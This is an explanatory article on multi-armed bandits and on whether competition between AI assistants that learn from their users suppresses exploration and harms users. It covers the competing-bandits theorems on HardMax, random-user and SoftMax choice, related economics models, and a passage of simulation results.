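# Does competition between AI assistants that learn from their users reduce exploration and harm users?

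## Exploration, and how an assistant learns from its users

A learning assistant, such as ChatGPT, is an AI assistant whose maker trains later versions partly on its users' conversations, reactions or choices. Suppose two firms each run a learning assistant, and users arrive one at a time and pick one of the two. Each firm sees only how its own users respond to its answers. Either firm could try a new way of answering that might be much better or much worse than its current one. But a user who gets a bad answer during the trial may switch to the rival, leaving the firm with one fewer customer and less to learn from. Do firms in this position stop trying new ways of answering, and are users worse off if they do?

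Mansour, Slivkins and Wu (2017) began the theoretical study of this problem in *Competing bandits*, and Aridor, Mansour and colleagues (2020) combined the theory with simulations in *Competing Bandits*. Both papers are motivated by platforms such as web search engines, so applying them to chat assistants requires some adaptation. The word "bandits" in both titles comes from an older problem in statistics.

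### The multi-armed bandit

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and after each choice sees only the chosen arm's reward. The name refers to a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that look alike but pay differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the example of a news site that shows each visitor one headline and records whether the visitor clicks. The site gets no data on whether the same visitor would have clicked on a different headline. In medical trials, the original application, a doctor likewise gives a patient one treatment and observes only how well that treatment works.

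A learner that never tries an option learns nothing about it. It therefore has a reason to explore, which means choosing an option that looks worse now to find out whether it is better. Exploitation means choosing the option that already looks best. The learner can do only one of these in each round.

Researchers score a learner by its regret, the reward it lost by not picking the best option from the start. If arm $a$ pays $\mu(a)$ on average, the best arm pays $\mu^*$, and the learner picks arm $a_t$ in round $t$, then regret after $T$ rounds is

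$$R(T) = \mu^* T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t).$$

How fast regret grows matters most. The average loss per round shrinks towards zero if regret grows more slowly than $T$, but stays the same if regret grows in proportion to $T$.

The simplest learner is the greedy algorithm, which always picks the option that looks best on current evidence and never explores on purpose. Suppose it samples each of two arms once, and the better arm returns 0 while the worse one returns 1. The worse arm's average will then always stay above 0, so the algorithm never tries the better arm again. If the better arm returns 1 with probability 90% and the worse one with probability 50%, this happens with probability 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. Those 5% of learners lose 0.4 per round on average in every later round, so expected regret grows in proportion to $T$. According to *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026),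 bandits with a fixed set of arms typically have some positive chance of such a failure.

Epsilon-greedy is a crude way to add exploration. The learner picks an arm at random with a small probability ε, and otherwise picks the arm that looks best so far. Thompson sampling is a cleverer method that picks each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. The learner draws one plausible value for each arm from its current beliefs and picks the arm with the highest draw.

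*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) shows the difference with three arms. The learner has tried the first two a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third only five times, with two successes. A greedy learner stays with the first arm and will hardly ever try the third. Epsilon-greedy does try the third, but explores the second just as often, even though the second is almost certainly worse than the first. Thompson sampling picks the first arm with probability 0.82, the third with probability 0.18 and the second practically never.

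Aridor and colleagues compare how regret grows with the number of rounds, $T$. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it grows like $T$ for greedy algorithms on a wide variety of problems, like $T^{2/3}$ for epsilon-greedy when exploration tapers off at the right speed, and like $\sqrt{T}$ for Thompson sampling. Over a million rounds, these rates give roughly 1,000,000, 10,000 and 1,000, respectively. They also warn that the algorithms that do best in the long run may do worse at the start, which could ruin a learner whose users can leave, though it wouldn't harm one working alone.

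Greedy learning can succeed in a contextual bandit, where the learner sees some information about the situation before each choice. An assistant is clearly in this position, since every request is different. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out when the greedy algorithm succeeds and when it fails. It succeeds if rewards depend linearly on the context and the contexts are varied enough, because varied requests provide the information that the learner would otherwise need to explore to get. If we assume only that rewards vary smoothly with the context, it fails on almost every instance. It is not obvious which case an assistant resembles, so the two-arm example alone does not show that a greedy assistant must get stuck.

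### One firm and two answer styles

In a simple example, a firm with no rival has an assistant that answers in style A, which the firm knows satisfies 60% of users. The firm could also use style B, which it has never tried. Style B satisfies 90% of users with probability 0.4 and only 20% with probability 0.6, so its expected satisfaction rate is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48, or 48%. A single trial is assumed to reveal which of the two rates is the true one.

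A greedy firm compares 0.60 with 0.48 and uses A. It learns nothing new about B, so it makes the same choice for every later user and stays at 0.60 for ever.

An exploring firm gives the first user B instead of A, which lowers that user's expected satisfaction by 0.12. The firm then knows which is better. With probability 0.4 it keeps B and satisfies 90% of users, and with probability 0.6 it goes back to A and satisfies 60%. The average is 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72, which is 0.12 higher than if it had never tried B. The expected gain on the second user therefore offsets the expected loss on the first, and the firm is ahead from the third user on.

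A firm that knew from the start which of the two possible kinds B was would also average 0.72, so regret here is the shortfall from 0.72, averaged over both kinds. For 1,000 users, regret is as follows.

| Policy | First user's expected satisfaction | Long-run average | Regret after 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.60 | 0.60 | 120 |
| Epsilon-greedy (ε = 0.1, never reduced) | 0.594 | 0.702 | about 20 |
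| Thompson sampling | 0.552 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Try B at once, then keep the better style | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.24 |

The table lists the policies in order of how well they treat the first user, which is also their order from worst to best in the long run. Epsilon-greedy never reaches 0.72 because it keeps giving one user in twenty the inferior style, even after it has learned which style is inferior.

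A real user gives something closer to a yes or a no, so one trial may not settle which kind B is, but the trial can still be worthwhile. After one "yes", the chance that B is the good kind rises from 0.4 to 0.75, which puts B's expected satisfaction at about 0.73, and the firm should continue with it. After one "no", the chance drops to about 0.08, and the firm should go back to A. The second user then gets 0.66 on average instead of 0.72, and the gains make up for the trial's initial loss by the third user instead of the second. However, if B is good, a firm that gives up after a single "no" will abandon it one time in ten.

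In all these versions, the first user bears the loss and later users benefit. Slivkins and colleagues note that people may see this as unfair to the current user, and list this among the reasons why exploration is hard to carry out on people. The calculation also depends on there being later users, which a firm with no rival can mostly take for granted. But if a rival offers style A at 0.60, a first user who knows that a trial is under way has good reason to go to the rival. The two-firm theorems start from this point.

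### How a language model becomes an assistant

The arms of a real assistant are less clearly defined than A and B. Knowing how firms build these systems helps show what the arms might be and what role users play.

In the first stage, pretraining, the firm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model is good at predicting the next word in a very large body of text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three main sources of training material: the public internet, data from partners, and material that users, hired trainers and researchers provide. According to the same document, the company also increasingly uses synthetic data, which models help to produce. User conversations are therefore one part of the training material, and how much they contribute is an empirical question.

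A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so the firm puts it through post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two steps for ChatGPT. The model first goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate good answers written by people or earlier models. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and the training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The ratings often come from a reward model, a second model trained on human judgements to predict which answers people would prefer. Anthropic also describes pretraining followed by substantial post-training for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which it released in September 2026.

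User data can enter at several of these points. A firm can use good conversations as examples for fine-tuning, or train a reward model on users' preferences. It can also use ratings directly as a reward signal, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in an April 2025 update that it withdrew within days. Ordinary conversation also contains feedback. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5% of the messages, the user was trying again and giving feedback, for instance by asking for more detail. Only 1.25% were praise. The researchers had a model use the feedback to rewrite the unsatisfactory answers, then trained it to prefer the rewrites to the originals. They present this as a departure from usual practice, which they say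 relied mainly on fixed collections of expert judgements.

None of this is exploration, because a firm can collect complaints about style A for years without learning anything about style B. The closest equivalent to pulling a new arm is an A/B test, in which a firm gives some users a new version, leaves the others on the old one, and compares the results. OpenAI runs such tests on a small number of users before a launch and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. By then the new version has been through automated evaluations, expert testing and safety checks, so the firm knows far more about it than a bandit learner knows about an untried arm. Answers also vary without any planned test, because a model generates them partly at random and can reply differently to the same question.

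The theory does not cover memory, the notes that many assistants store about an individual user, such as a profession or a preference for short replies, and consult in later conversations. Memory improves the answers for that one user, while training on conversations changes the weights and so changes the model for everyone. The two have separate controls. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* explains that a user can turn off the switch for training, called "Improve the model for everyone", and still keep a chat history. Training is also hard to undo. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings* explains that when a user withdraws permission, the data stays in the models that the company has already trained.

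The two kinds of learning affect competition between firms differently. If training on one user's conversations improves the assistant, later users benefit and the firm's position against its rival improves. An assistant that only remembers a user gives that user a reason to stay but does nothing for the next one. In the theory, "learning from users" means the first kind, where the improvement is shared.

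### Three roles for users, and three comparisons

Mansour and colleagues observed that users play three roles at once in such a market. They bring in revenue as customers, provide data, and choose between the firms in their own interest. In the ordinary bandit problem, users only provide data, and the next round always comes, however badly the last one went. When users can choose between firms, the number of rounds a learner gets depends on how it has treated people so far. This can produce a data feedback loop, in which more users bring more data, which improves quality and attracts more users. The loop also runs in reverse, and Aridor and colleagues call the extreme case a "death spiral".

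For actual assistants, the customer who chooses the product is not always a source of training data. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that the company trains on personal conversations unless the user opts out, and by default does not train on those of business customers. A company that buys ChatGPT for its staff therefore chooses the assistant and pays for it, but usually supplies no training data. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training* states that consumer chats go into general training if the user allows it, and that clicking a feedback button can also provide material. A firm that loses a user therefore always loses revenue, but only sometimes loses training data.

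The opening question contains two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that competition reduces exploration, meaning that firms adopt learning methods that try out less than they otherwise would. The second is that this lowers user welfare, the benefit users actually get. Less exploration doesn't necessarily lower welfare, because it spares present users some bad answers, and if most new styles are bad, users lose little when firms don't try them. Welfare can also differ from the feedback that firms observe. In the A/B example "satisfied" referred to both, but a user may click thumbs-up on an answer that does them no good.

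Both claims also need a point of comparison. One possibility is a monopolist, which can explore because it keeps its users through a bad trial and gets all of the data. But if people pay the same subscription whether or not they are satisfied, it gains nothing by discovering that B is good. Another is softer competition, where some users come to a firm out of habit or by chance, whatever its present quality, so the firm still gets users while it experiments. The most demanding standard is an ideal planner who picks the policy with the highest total benefit to present and future users. With 1,000 users, the planner tries B once and averages almost 0.72.

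Whether competition harms users can depend on what it is compared with. Two greedy firms that both offer style A leave their users 0.12 worse off than the planner would, but better off than would a monopolist that cuts its costs and offers something worth 0.50.

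## The case that competition suppresses exploration

A greedy firm in the A/B example gives up a possible gain of 0.12 per user because it has no incentive to look for one. Mansour and colleagues proved that in a simple market, a rival can discourage exploration further by making greed the only safe strategy, even when a better algorithm is free to adopt. They presented the theorems at a computer science conference in 2018. Aridor and colleagues restated them, added simulations and published the combined version in a journal in February 2025.

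The answer turns out to depend mostly on how users choose between the firms, and much less on anything the firms do.

### The market

Two firms face the same bandit problem, with the same answer styles and the same unknown satisfaction rates. Users arrive one at a time. Each picks a firm, gets one answer, is either satisfied (a reward of 1) or not (0), and never returns. Only the chosen firm sees the result, so a firm's algorithm advances a step only when a user picks that firm. If a firm has served 40 of the first 1,000 users, its algorithm is at step 41.

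Each firm commits to a learning algorithm before the first user arrives and keeps it throughout. Firms charge no prices and compete for market share, meaning the expected number of users they serve. Aridor and colleagues argue that fixed algorithms reflect industry practice because exploration is hard enough to deploy without adding reactions to a competitor, and a competitor's exploration strategy is usually secret.

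The assumptions about what users know are less natural. Each user knows both firms' algorithms, the prior (the probabilities of how good each style might be) and their own place in the queue. They don't know which firms earlier users picked or whether the answers were any good, so they have to work out how good each firm should be, on average, by their turn.

Write $\text{rew}_i(n)$ for the expected satisfaction of the $n$-th user that firm $i$ serves. For a firm that tries style B at once and then keeps the better style, this is 0.48 for $n = 1$ and 0.72 from then on. User $t$ doesn't know how many people firm $i$ has already served, a number written $n_i(t)$, and therefore averages over the possibilities:

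$$Q_i(t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{rew}_i(n_i(t) + 1)\right].$$

The user then picks firm 1 with probability $f(Q_1(t) - Q_2(t))$. The response function $f$ turns the perceived quality gap into a probability, which is above one half when firm 1 looks better and below one half when firm 2 does. The theorems cover three kinds of response function.

| Response function | Chance that a user picks the worse-looking firm |
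|---|---|
| HardMax | 0, however small the gap |
| HardMax with random users | A fixed $\varepsilon_0$, however large the gap |
| SoftMax | Close to one half for a small gap, lower for a larger one, never below some $\varepsilon_0$ |

In this setup, a firm that has discovered that B satisfies 90% of users has no way to show it, because users judge the firm by its average over all the ways its experiments might have gone. The theorists accept this because it lets them reduce each algorithm to a single curve of expected rewards and compare the curves. Mansour and colleagues called it a major open question whether a workable theory could let users see how earlier users fared. The simulations in the joint paper do give firms a visible reputation.

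Aridor and colleagues note, however, that the theorems still hold if all users share the same beliefs about the firms, even if those beliefs are false. In this model, a firm with a reputation for experimenting on its customers would lose them even if it had never run an experiment.

### When every user takes the better-looking firm

In the A/B example, a greedy firm competes with an exploring firm under HardMax. The first user compares 0.60 at the greedy firm with 0.48 at the exploring firm and picks the greedy firm. That firm serves style A and learns nothing about B, so every later user faces the same comparison and makes the same choice. All users get 0.60. The exploring firm would have been worth 0.72 on average from its second user onwards, but it never attracts a first user.

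Under HardMax, the explorer can't keep attracting users by delaying its experiment until it has built up a user base. Suppose it promises to behave greedily for its first ten users and to try B on its eleventh. The first ten people to arrive can't tell the firms apart, so they choose at random. The eleventh person reasons that there is a $1/2^{10}$ chance, about one in a thousand, that all ten went to the explorer, in which case the next answer there will be the trial. That lowers the explorer's expected quality from 0.60 by 0.12/1,024, or roughly 0.0001, which is enough to send the eleventh person and everyone after to the greedy firm.

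Theorem 4.2 of the joint paper generalizes this. Suppose that users follow HardMax and split evenly when the firms look equal, that firm 1 is greedy, and that firm 2's algorithm first departs from greedy at its own step $n_0$. Then every user from number $n_0$ onwards picks firm 1.

**Any departure from greedy lowers the expected reward at that step.** Before step $n_0$, the two algorithms behave identically, so they have the same information on average. A greedy algorithm picks the style with the highest expected reward given that information. The theorem assumes that no two styles ever tie exactly, so any other pick is strictly worse. From user $n_0$'s perspective, there is some chance that firm 2 has reached the step where it departs from greedy, and otherwise the firms are equally good, so firm 1 looks strictly better.

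**A firm that falls behind gets no data to help it recover.** Once a user strictly prefers firm 1, that user chooses it and adds to its data. Greedy learning never gets worse on average with more data, so firm 1 looks at least as good to the next user. Firm 2 has served nobody since, so it looks the same as before. The next user therefore also chooses firm 1, as does everyone after that. Aridor and colleagues call this the "sudden-death" property.

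The second part assumes Bayesian monotonicity, which means that an algorithm's expected reward never falls from one step to the next. The joint paper mistakenly adds that regret per step is then "non-decreasing". It is non-increasing, because regret per step is the best achievable reward minus the expected reward. The 2017 paper gives the correct direction.

Strangely, nobody in the theorem ever receives an exploratory answer. From user $n_0$ onwards everyone goes to firm 1, so firm 2 has served at most $n_0 - 1$ people and never reaches the step at which it would have explored. Firm 2 loses the market because it plans to explore. Real users mostly don't know what a firm plans, and would react to bad answers or to what they heard about them. The theorem is therefore best read as a limiting case, in which users are perfectly informed about plans and react to any difference at all.

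In that case, a greedy firm gets, on average, at least half of the users before number $n_0$, and it gets all of them afterwards. No strategy does better against the same opponent. Either firm can secure exactly half of the market by copying its rival, but if one firm chose anything other than greedy, the other could take more than half by being greedy. So the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither firm gains by switching alone, is for both to be greedy. This holds even if firms can pick their algorithm at random.

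Aridor and colleagues show that the result doesn't depend on impatient managers. It holds even if a firm values later users far more than early ones, because a firm that explores under HardMax has no later users. The result does depend on users being short-sighted, since each one cares only about a single answer, and far-sighted users can behave differently.

How much users lose depends on how badly greedy learning does. In the A/B example they lose 0.12 each, but they may lose very little when requests are varied enough for greedy learning to succeed.

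HardMax is also very sensitive to how users break ties. Suppose that 51% of users pick firm 1 when the firms look equal, perhaps because it comes first in a list, and that one user's reaction is enough to change a greedy firm's choice of style. The second user then reasons that firm 1 is slightly more likely to have served the first user and learned something, so it is the better choice. Every user from the second on picks firm 1, whatever the rival does. If ties always go to firm 1, it can keep the whole market without learning, by serving the style that looked best at the start.

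### When some users choose at random

Now suppose that one user in five picks a firm at random and the rest follow HardMax. Half of the random users go to each firm, so each user still chooses the worse-looking firm with probability 0.1, regardless of its current quality.

In the A/B example, the explorer's expected quality is 0.48 if it has served nobody yet and 0.72 if it has served someone. While it looks worse, the chance that all $t-1$ earlier users went elsewhere is $0.9^{t-1}$. So user $t$ expects

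$$Q(t) = 0.48 + 0.24\,(1 - 0.9^{\,t-1}).$$

The explorer's expected quality is 0.592 for the seventh user and 0.605 for the eighth. The greedy firm's is 0.60, so the eighth user is the first to prefer the explorer. From then on, the explorer gets each user with probability 0.9. Its expected quality rises to 0.709 for the ninth user, and it serves 894 of 1,000 users on average.

Theorem 4.8 gives a general version, in which a much better algorithm wins after a learning phase. It measures an algorithm by its expected shortfall at step $n$, written $B(n)$: the reward of the best style minus the reward that the algorithm gets. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the shortfall shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ for Thompson sampling and like $n^{-1/3}$ for a well-tuned epsilon-greedy algorithm, while for greedy it often doesn't shrink to zero at all. Firm 1's algorithm is "much better" if, from some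 step $n_0$ on,

$$B_1(\varepsilon_0 n/2) < \tfrac{1}{2} B_2(n).$$

The condition requires firm 1's shortfall to be less than half its rival's, even when firm 1 has served only a fraction $\varepsilon_0/2$ as many people. Random users alone give firm 1 about $\varepsilon_0 t$ of the first $t$ users on average, and almost certainly at least $\varepsilon_0 t/2$ once $t$ is large. So firm 1 looks better than its rival would even if the rival had served all $t$ users, and all the non-random users choose firm 1.

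The learning phase can be long. When $n^{-1/2}$ is compared with $n^{-1/3}$ and the constants are set to one, the condition holds only after 512,000 users if $\varepsilon_0 = 0.1$, and only after 512 million if $\varepsilon_0 = 0.01$. Cutting the free users to a tenth multiplies the number of users needed by a thousand. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the better firm may well get ahead sooner, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

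If firms must choose from a short menu of algorithms and one is much better than all the others in this sense, both firms choose it in equilibrium, provided the market lasts long enough. However, a few inattentive users don't fully solve the problem, because a firm can also choose an algorithm in between.

Any algorithm that explores loses to a copy of itself that makes the greedy choice with probability $p$ and otherwise follows the original, if $(1-\varepsilon_0)(1-p) > \varepsilon_0$ (Theorem 4.10). To keep the proof simple, the copy ignores what it sees on its greedy turns. With $\varepsilon_0 = 0.1$, the copy can be greedy up to 88% of the time and still win.

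In the A/B example, the original tries B on its first user and offers that user 0.48. A copy with $p = 0.8$ tries B with probability 0.2 and offers 0.576, so the first user prefers it. The copy then gets 90% of users and explores on a fifth of them, so it has an 18% chance of trying B with each arriving user. The original explores on every user it gets, but it gets only 10% of users, so its chance is 10%. The copy therefore learns more slowly per user served but faster over time, and it stays ahead permanently.

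A second copy can do the same to the first by exploring on one user in 25, and a third by exploring on one in 125. If each had 90% of the market, the three copies would take on average about 6, 28 and 139 users to try B. So every exploring firm loses to one that explores somewhat less. But a firm that explores with any positive probability beats a purely greedy rival, and is ahead by the eleventh user at the latest.

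This is why pure equilibria, in which each firm settles on one algorithm, typically don't exist in this market. The only candidate is for both firms to be greedy, but if greedy learning is poor and the market lasts long enough, either firm gains by switching to a better algorithm. There may still be an equilibrium in which firms pick algorithms at random, but Aridor and colleagues doubt this applies here, since each firm's choice becomes known and a rival could respond to it. The theory predicts constant pressure to explore a little less than the competitor, but not the level of exploration at which that pressure stops.

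### When the choice varies smoothly

Much of this behaviour comes from users who switch assistants over a quality difference of 0.0001. In the SoftMax model of user choice, a small gap in quality moves only a few users, and with no gap they split evenly between the assistants. The logit rule, a standard model of consumer choice in economics, is one example of SoftMax.

Suppose a user picks a firm with probability one half plus half of its quality lead. In the A/B example, the explorer starts 0.12 behind, so the first user still picks it with probability 0.44. It is ahead by the third user, and its lead grows to 0.12, which gives it 56% of users. The copy that explores one time in five is no longer the better strategy either. It leads the original for the first two users but trails from the third on, because the original now gets enough users early to complete its trial.

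The condition on the better algorithm is generally much weaker under SoftMax. Theorem 4.19 requires only that firm 1 have a slightly smaller shortfall than its rival when it has served slightly fewer users. An algorithm whose shortfall is always 20% smaller than its rival's at the same step meets this condition. The same algorithm would never meet the condition for HardMax with random users if $\varepsilon_0 = 0.1$ and both shortfalls shrink like $n^{-1/2}$.

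The proof follows the market through two phases. At first the better algorithm may trail, but it always gets some users, so its shortfall shrinks. The gap between the firms then shrinks too, and with a smooth response function a small gap means a nearly even split. Once both firms have served similar numbers of people, the better algorithm has the smaller shortfall and moves ahead. From some point on, firm 1 gets user $t$ with probability at least

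$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{c_0\,\alpha_0}{4}\,B_2(t),$$

where $c_0$ is the least slope of the response function near zero and $\alpha_0$ measures how much better firm 1's algorithm is.

The better firm's advantage is small when both firms learn well, because both shortfalls go to zero and users have less and less to choose between. If the rival falls short of the best style by 0.01 and the slope is one half, even a perfect firm gets only 50.5% of users. The better firm's extra users still add up, in proportion to the rival's accumulated regret. With a slope of one half, $\alpha_0 = 0.4$ and a rival shortfall of $t^{-1/3}$, the guaranteed gain is about 750 users in a million. Aridor and colleagues stress elsewhere that better exploration takes substantial investment in infrastructure and staff, and 750 extra users might not cover the cost. The model leaves out such costs, so the better algorithm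 wins there. The reward for exploring is much larger against a greedy rival stuck with an inferior style, as the 56% in the example shows.

### The inverted U

Mansour and colleagues arranged these results by intensity of competition. Under HardMax, where a firm loses all its users as soon as it falls behind, both firms use greedy algorithms. When some users choose at random, firms adopt an algorithm that is much better than the alternatives. Under SoftMax, a modest improvement is enough. When all users choose at random, quality has no effect on market share, so a firm has no reason to improve. The quality of the algorithm therefore rises and then falls as competition weakens, in an upside-down U.

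Economists have discussed a similar curve relating competition to innovation since Joseph Schumpeter's work in 1942. They usually explain it by comparing the cost of research with the profit from a better product, and they assume that a better product helps the firm that has it. In the bandit model, a firm with a better algorithm can lose to its competitors even if the algorithm costs it nothing.

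The curve also appears in the market with random users when we vary the number of random users. The next table shows this for the A/B example, with an explorer against a greedy firm and 1,000 users in total. If both firms were greedy, each would get 500 users on average.

| Chance that the worse-looking firm gets a user | First user to prefer the explorer | Explorer's expected users | Gain from exploring |
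|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | −500 |
| 0.001 | 694th | 307 | −193 |
| 0.01 | 70th | 922 | +422 |
| 0.1 | 8th | 894 | +394 |
| 0.3 | 3rd | 699 | +199 |
| 0.5 | 3rd | 500 | 0 |

Exploring gains a firm the most users here when the worse-looking firm gets about one user in a hundred, which is still fierce competition. That share also depends on how long the market lasts. With 10,000 users instead of 1,000, the firm in the second row would gain about 4,300 users by exploring, rather than lose 193. Exploring gains users in any market that lasts long enough, unless the worse-looking firm gets no users at all. Real markets surely have some users who choose by habit or chance, so the HardMax theorem matters less there than how many such users there are and how long an experiment takes to produce a net gain in users.

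The curve is also hard to read as a lesson about competition because the number of firms stays at two throughout, and only how closely users follow quality changes. Mansour and colleagues openly treat the rationality of users and the severity of competition as a single variable. A regulator who made switching easier would move the market towards HardMax, but one who broke up a large firm might not move it along this curve at all.

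Monopoly has no single place on the curve either. A monopolist that earns the same from every user has no reason to explore, but one whose income rises with user satisfaction would choose the best algorithm available. It would also learn from every user, while two competitors would each learn from only part of the market. Aridor and colleagues point out that users would be better off under this kind of monopoly than under competition.

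### Firms that experiment with prices

Older economics research on experimenting firms reached different conclusions, largely because those firms could set prices. In the A/B example, the explorer offers its first user an answer worth 0.12 less than the rival's. If the explorer could charge that user 0.12 less, the user would have no reason to leave, and the explorer might earn the money back later.

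Bergemann and Välimäki's *Market Diffusion with Two-Sided Learning* models an established firm that competes on price with a newcomer whose product is of unknown quality. Everyone sees how the product performs for those who buy it. QuantEcon's lecture on the model, which has the same title, shows that the established firm charges more than it would if there were nothing to learn. This gives the newcomer more customers, and the established firm accepts that because only the newcomer's sales can reveal how good the rival product is. The market as a whole tries the new product too much when people are pessimistic about it and too little when they are optimistic. With the lecture's numbers, the switch comes when the new product has a 20% chance of being better.

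*Experimentation in Markets* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2000) also assumes price competition and public results, but it finds too much experimentation in a single market, the opposite of the greedy result. If the firm launches the product in many separate markets, sales approach the efficient level as the number of markets grows. *Price Dispersion and Learning in a Dynamic Differentiated-Goods Duopoly* (Keller and Rady, 2003) models firms that vary their prices to learn how sensitive customers are to price differences, rather than to learn about product quality.

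These models differ from the competing bandits model in two assumptions. First, a firm can compensate buyers for the risk of a trial, whereas users in the bandit model bear that risk without compensation. Second, trial results are public, so a firm still learns from the experience of a customer it has lost, whereas in the bandit model it loses that data. An assistant that is free or sold at a flat monthly price is closer to the bandit model on the first point, because it has no obvious way to charge less for a risky answer.

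Competition also reduces exploration in a model unrelated to the sudden-death argument. *How Does Competition Affect Exploration vs. Exploitation?* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) models firms that learn each person's tastes while recommending content to people who use several services at once. Competing firms put more weight on the next recommendation and less on learning than a monopoly does. When users are impatient, competition also lowers the return from developing an algorithm that plans ahead.

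The paper's welfare result is less gloomy, because an algorithm that plans ahead always benefits users under competition, though it can hurt them under a monopoly. The firms in the paper learn about one person at a time, which is closer to an assistant's memory than to training on everyone's conversations, so the result doesn't directly apply to the bandit model, where learning is shared across users.

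## Simulated markets: death spirals, head starts and welfare

*The Perils of Exploration under Competition* (Aridor, Liu and colleagues, 2019) simulates a market in which users judge a firm by its recent results, rather than by its plans as in the theorems. A firm in this market loses users when its answers have been worse than its rival's, even if only through bad luck. It can't lose everyone merely by planning to explore later, as it can under the HardMax theorem. The later joint paper reprints the simulations with small changes to some market shares. In it, Aridor and colleagues warn that the theorems and the simulations reach similar conclusions but don't justify each other, because the models differ.

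### The set-up

Two firms face the same ten arms, which we can think of as ten answer styles. Each answer either satisfies the user or doesn't. A firm's reputation is the average of its last 100 results, and each of 2,000 users picks the firm with the better reputation, which is HardMax applied to past results. Each firm serves some users before competition begins, so that the first user to choose has reputations to compare. This "warm start" lasts for 20, 250 or 500 users, whom the firm gets regardless of its quality.

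Each firm uses one of three algorithms: greedy, epsilon-greedy (which tries a random style 5% of the time) or Thompson sampling. All three start by treating every satisfaction rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely for each style. The greedy firm in the theorems knew the true odds, which is the main reason greedy always does best under HardMax in the theorems but only sometimes in the simulations.

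The problems come from three families. In needle-in-haystack problems, one style satisfies 70% of users and the other nine each satisfy 50%. In uniform problems, the share of users each style satisfies is a random number between 25% and 75%. In heavy-tailed problems, about a third of the styles satisfy either fewer than 10% or more than 90% of users, and the best of the ten typically satisfies about 98%.

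Aridor and colleagues drew 1,000 problems from each family and ran every pair of algorithms on the same problems with the same table of random results, so that luck wouldn't favour one pair over another. They chose 2,000 users because the algorithms, running alone, were levelling off by then but still learning, so the number isn't an estimate of the size of a real market. Without a rival, Thompson sampling did best and greedy did worst in all three families, as expected.

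### Starting at the same time

The order can reverse when a firm has a rival. The table shows the average market share of a firm using Thompson sampling when competing against a greedy firm, with a margin of error of two or three percentage points.

| Family of problems | Warm start of 20 users | 250 users | 500 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed | 31% | 72% | 75% |
| Uniform | 44% | 52% | 58% |
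| Needle-in-haystack | 68% | 62% | 65% |

The 31% is an average over runs with very different outcomes. In a repeat of the same contest on heavy-tailed problems, Aridor and colleagues report an average share of 29% for the firm using Thompson sampling, with a variance of 0.20 between runs. The variance would be 0.21 if one firm took every user in every run. So the firm using Thompson sampling gets nearly the whole market in about three runs out of ten, and nearly nothing in the rest.

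Thompson sampling loses so often after a short warm start because it begins by spreading its users over the ten styles, with no evidence yet to favour any of them. On average, a random style satisfies half of the users. The greedy algorithm's estimate for an untried style is also 50%, so it drops a style once the estimate falls below that and stays with one that is doing better. On heavy-tailed problems it can quickly find a good style, so after 20 users it usually has a better average than Thompson sampling.

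The same rule can leave a greedy firm stuck with a worse style. Suppose the firm tries a style that satisfies 70% of users. There is a 40% chance that successes will outnumber failures after every trial, in which case the firm never looks for the style that would have satisfied 98%.

Aridor and colleagues measured the early handicap by running the algorithms separately and calculating, at each point in time, the fraction of problems on which Thompson sampling had the better reputation. They call the time when this fraction is below one half the "exploration disadvantage period". Heavy-tailed and uniform problems have such a period. They attribute the jump from 31% to 72% to the longer warm start, which gets the firm through some or all of this period before any user can leave.

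Needle-in-haystack problems have no such period. Their styles are never worse than 50%, so testing does little harm at first, and Thompson sampling also finds the best style faster than in the other families. Thompson sampling wins even from a warm start of 20.

These shares determine what firms would choose. On heavy-tailed problems with a warm start of 20, both firms choose greedy. With a warm start of 250, Thompson sampling easily beats both alternatives, and both firms choose it. The uniform case is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. After 20 users, greedy and epsilon-greedy split the market evenly, and greedy is the equilibrium only because Aridor and colleagues assume that a firm will pick the simpler of two equally good algorithms. That assumption is reasonable, since exploration costs money to build, but it means that this cost explains part of the result they attribute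 to reputation.

A better average isn't enough to win, either. On heavy-tailed problems, epsilon-greedy running alone has a higher average reputation than greedy in the long run, yet greedy takes 60% of the market from it after a warm start of 250 and 56% after 500. Users choose whichever firm is ahead, however small its lead. For example, one firm might satisfy 68% of users in every run, while a greedy rival satisfies 70% in six runs out of ten and gets stuck at 50% in the other four. The greedy firm averages only 62%, but it wins six markets out of ten. Aridor and colleagues found this pattern when they compared greedy with Thompson sampling on needle-in-haystack problems. Greedy did slightly better when it had found the needle and much worse when it hadn't.

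### How fast the market settles

To detect death spirals, Aridor and colleagues recorded the last user in each run who picked a different firm from the previous user. After that point, one firm gets every user.

The market usually settles on one firm early. When Thompson sampling competes with greedy on heavy-tailed problems after a warm start of 20, the average settling point is user 68 and the median is 0, which means that all 2,000 users picked the same firm in at least half of the runs. With a warm start of 250, the average rises to 560, but the median is still below 10. Markets take longest to settle on uniform problems, with a median of about 677 after a warm start of 250.

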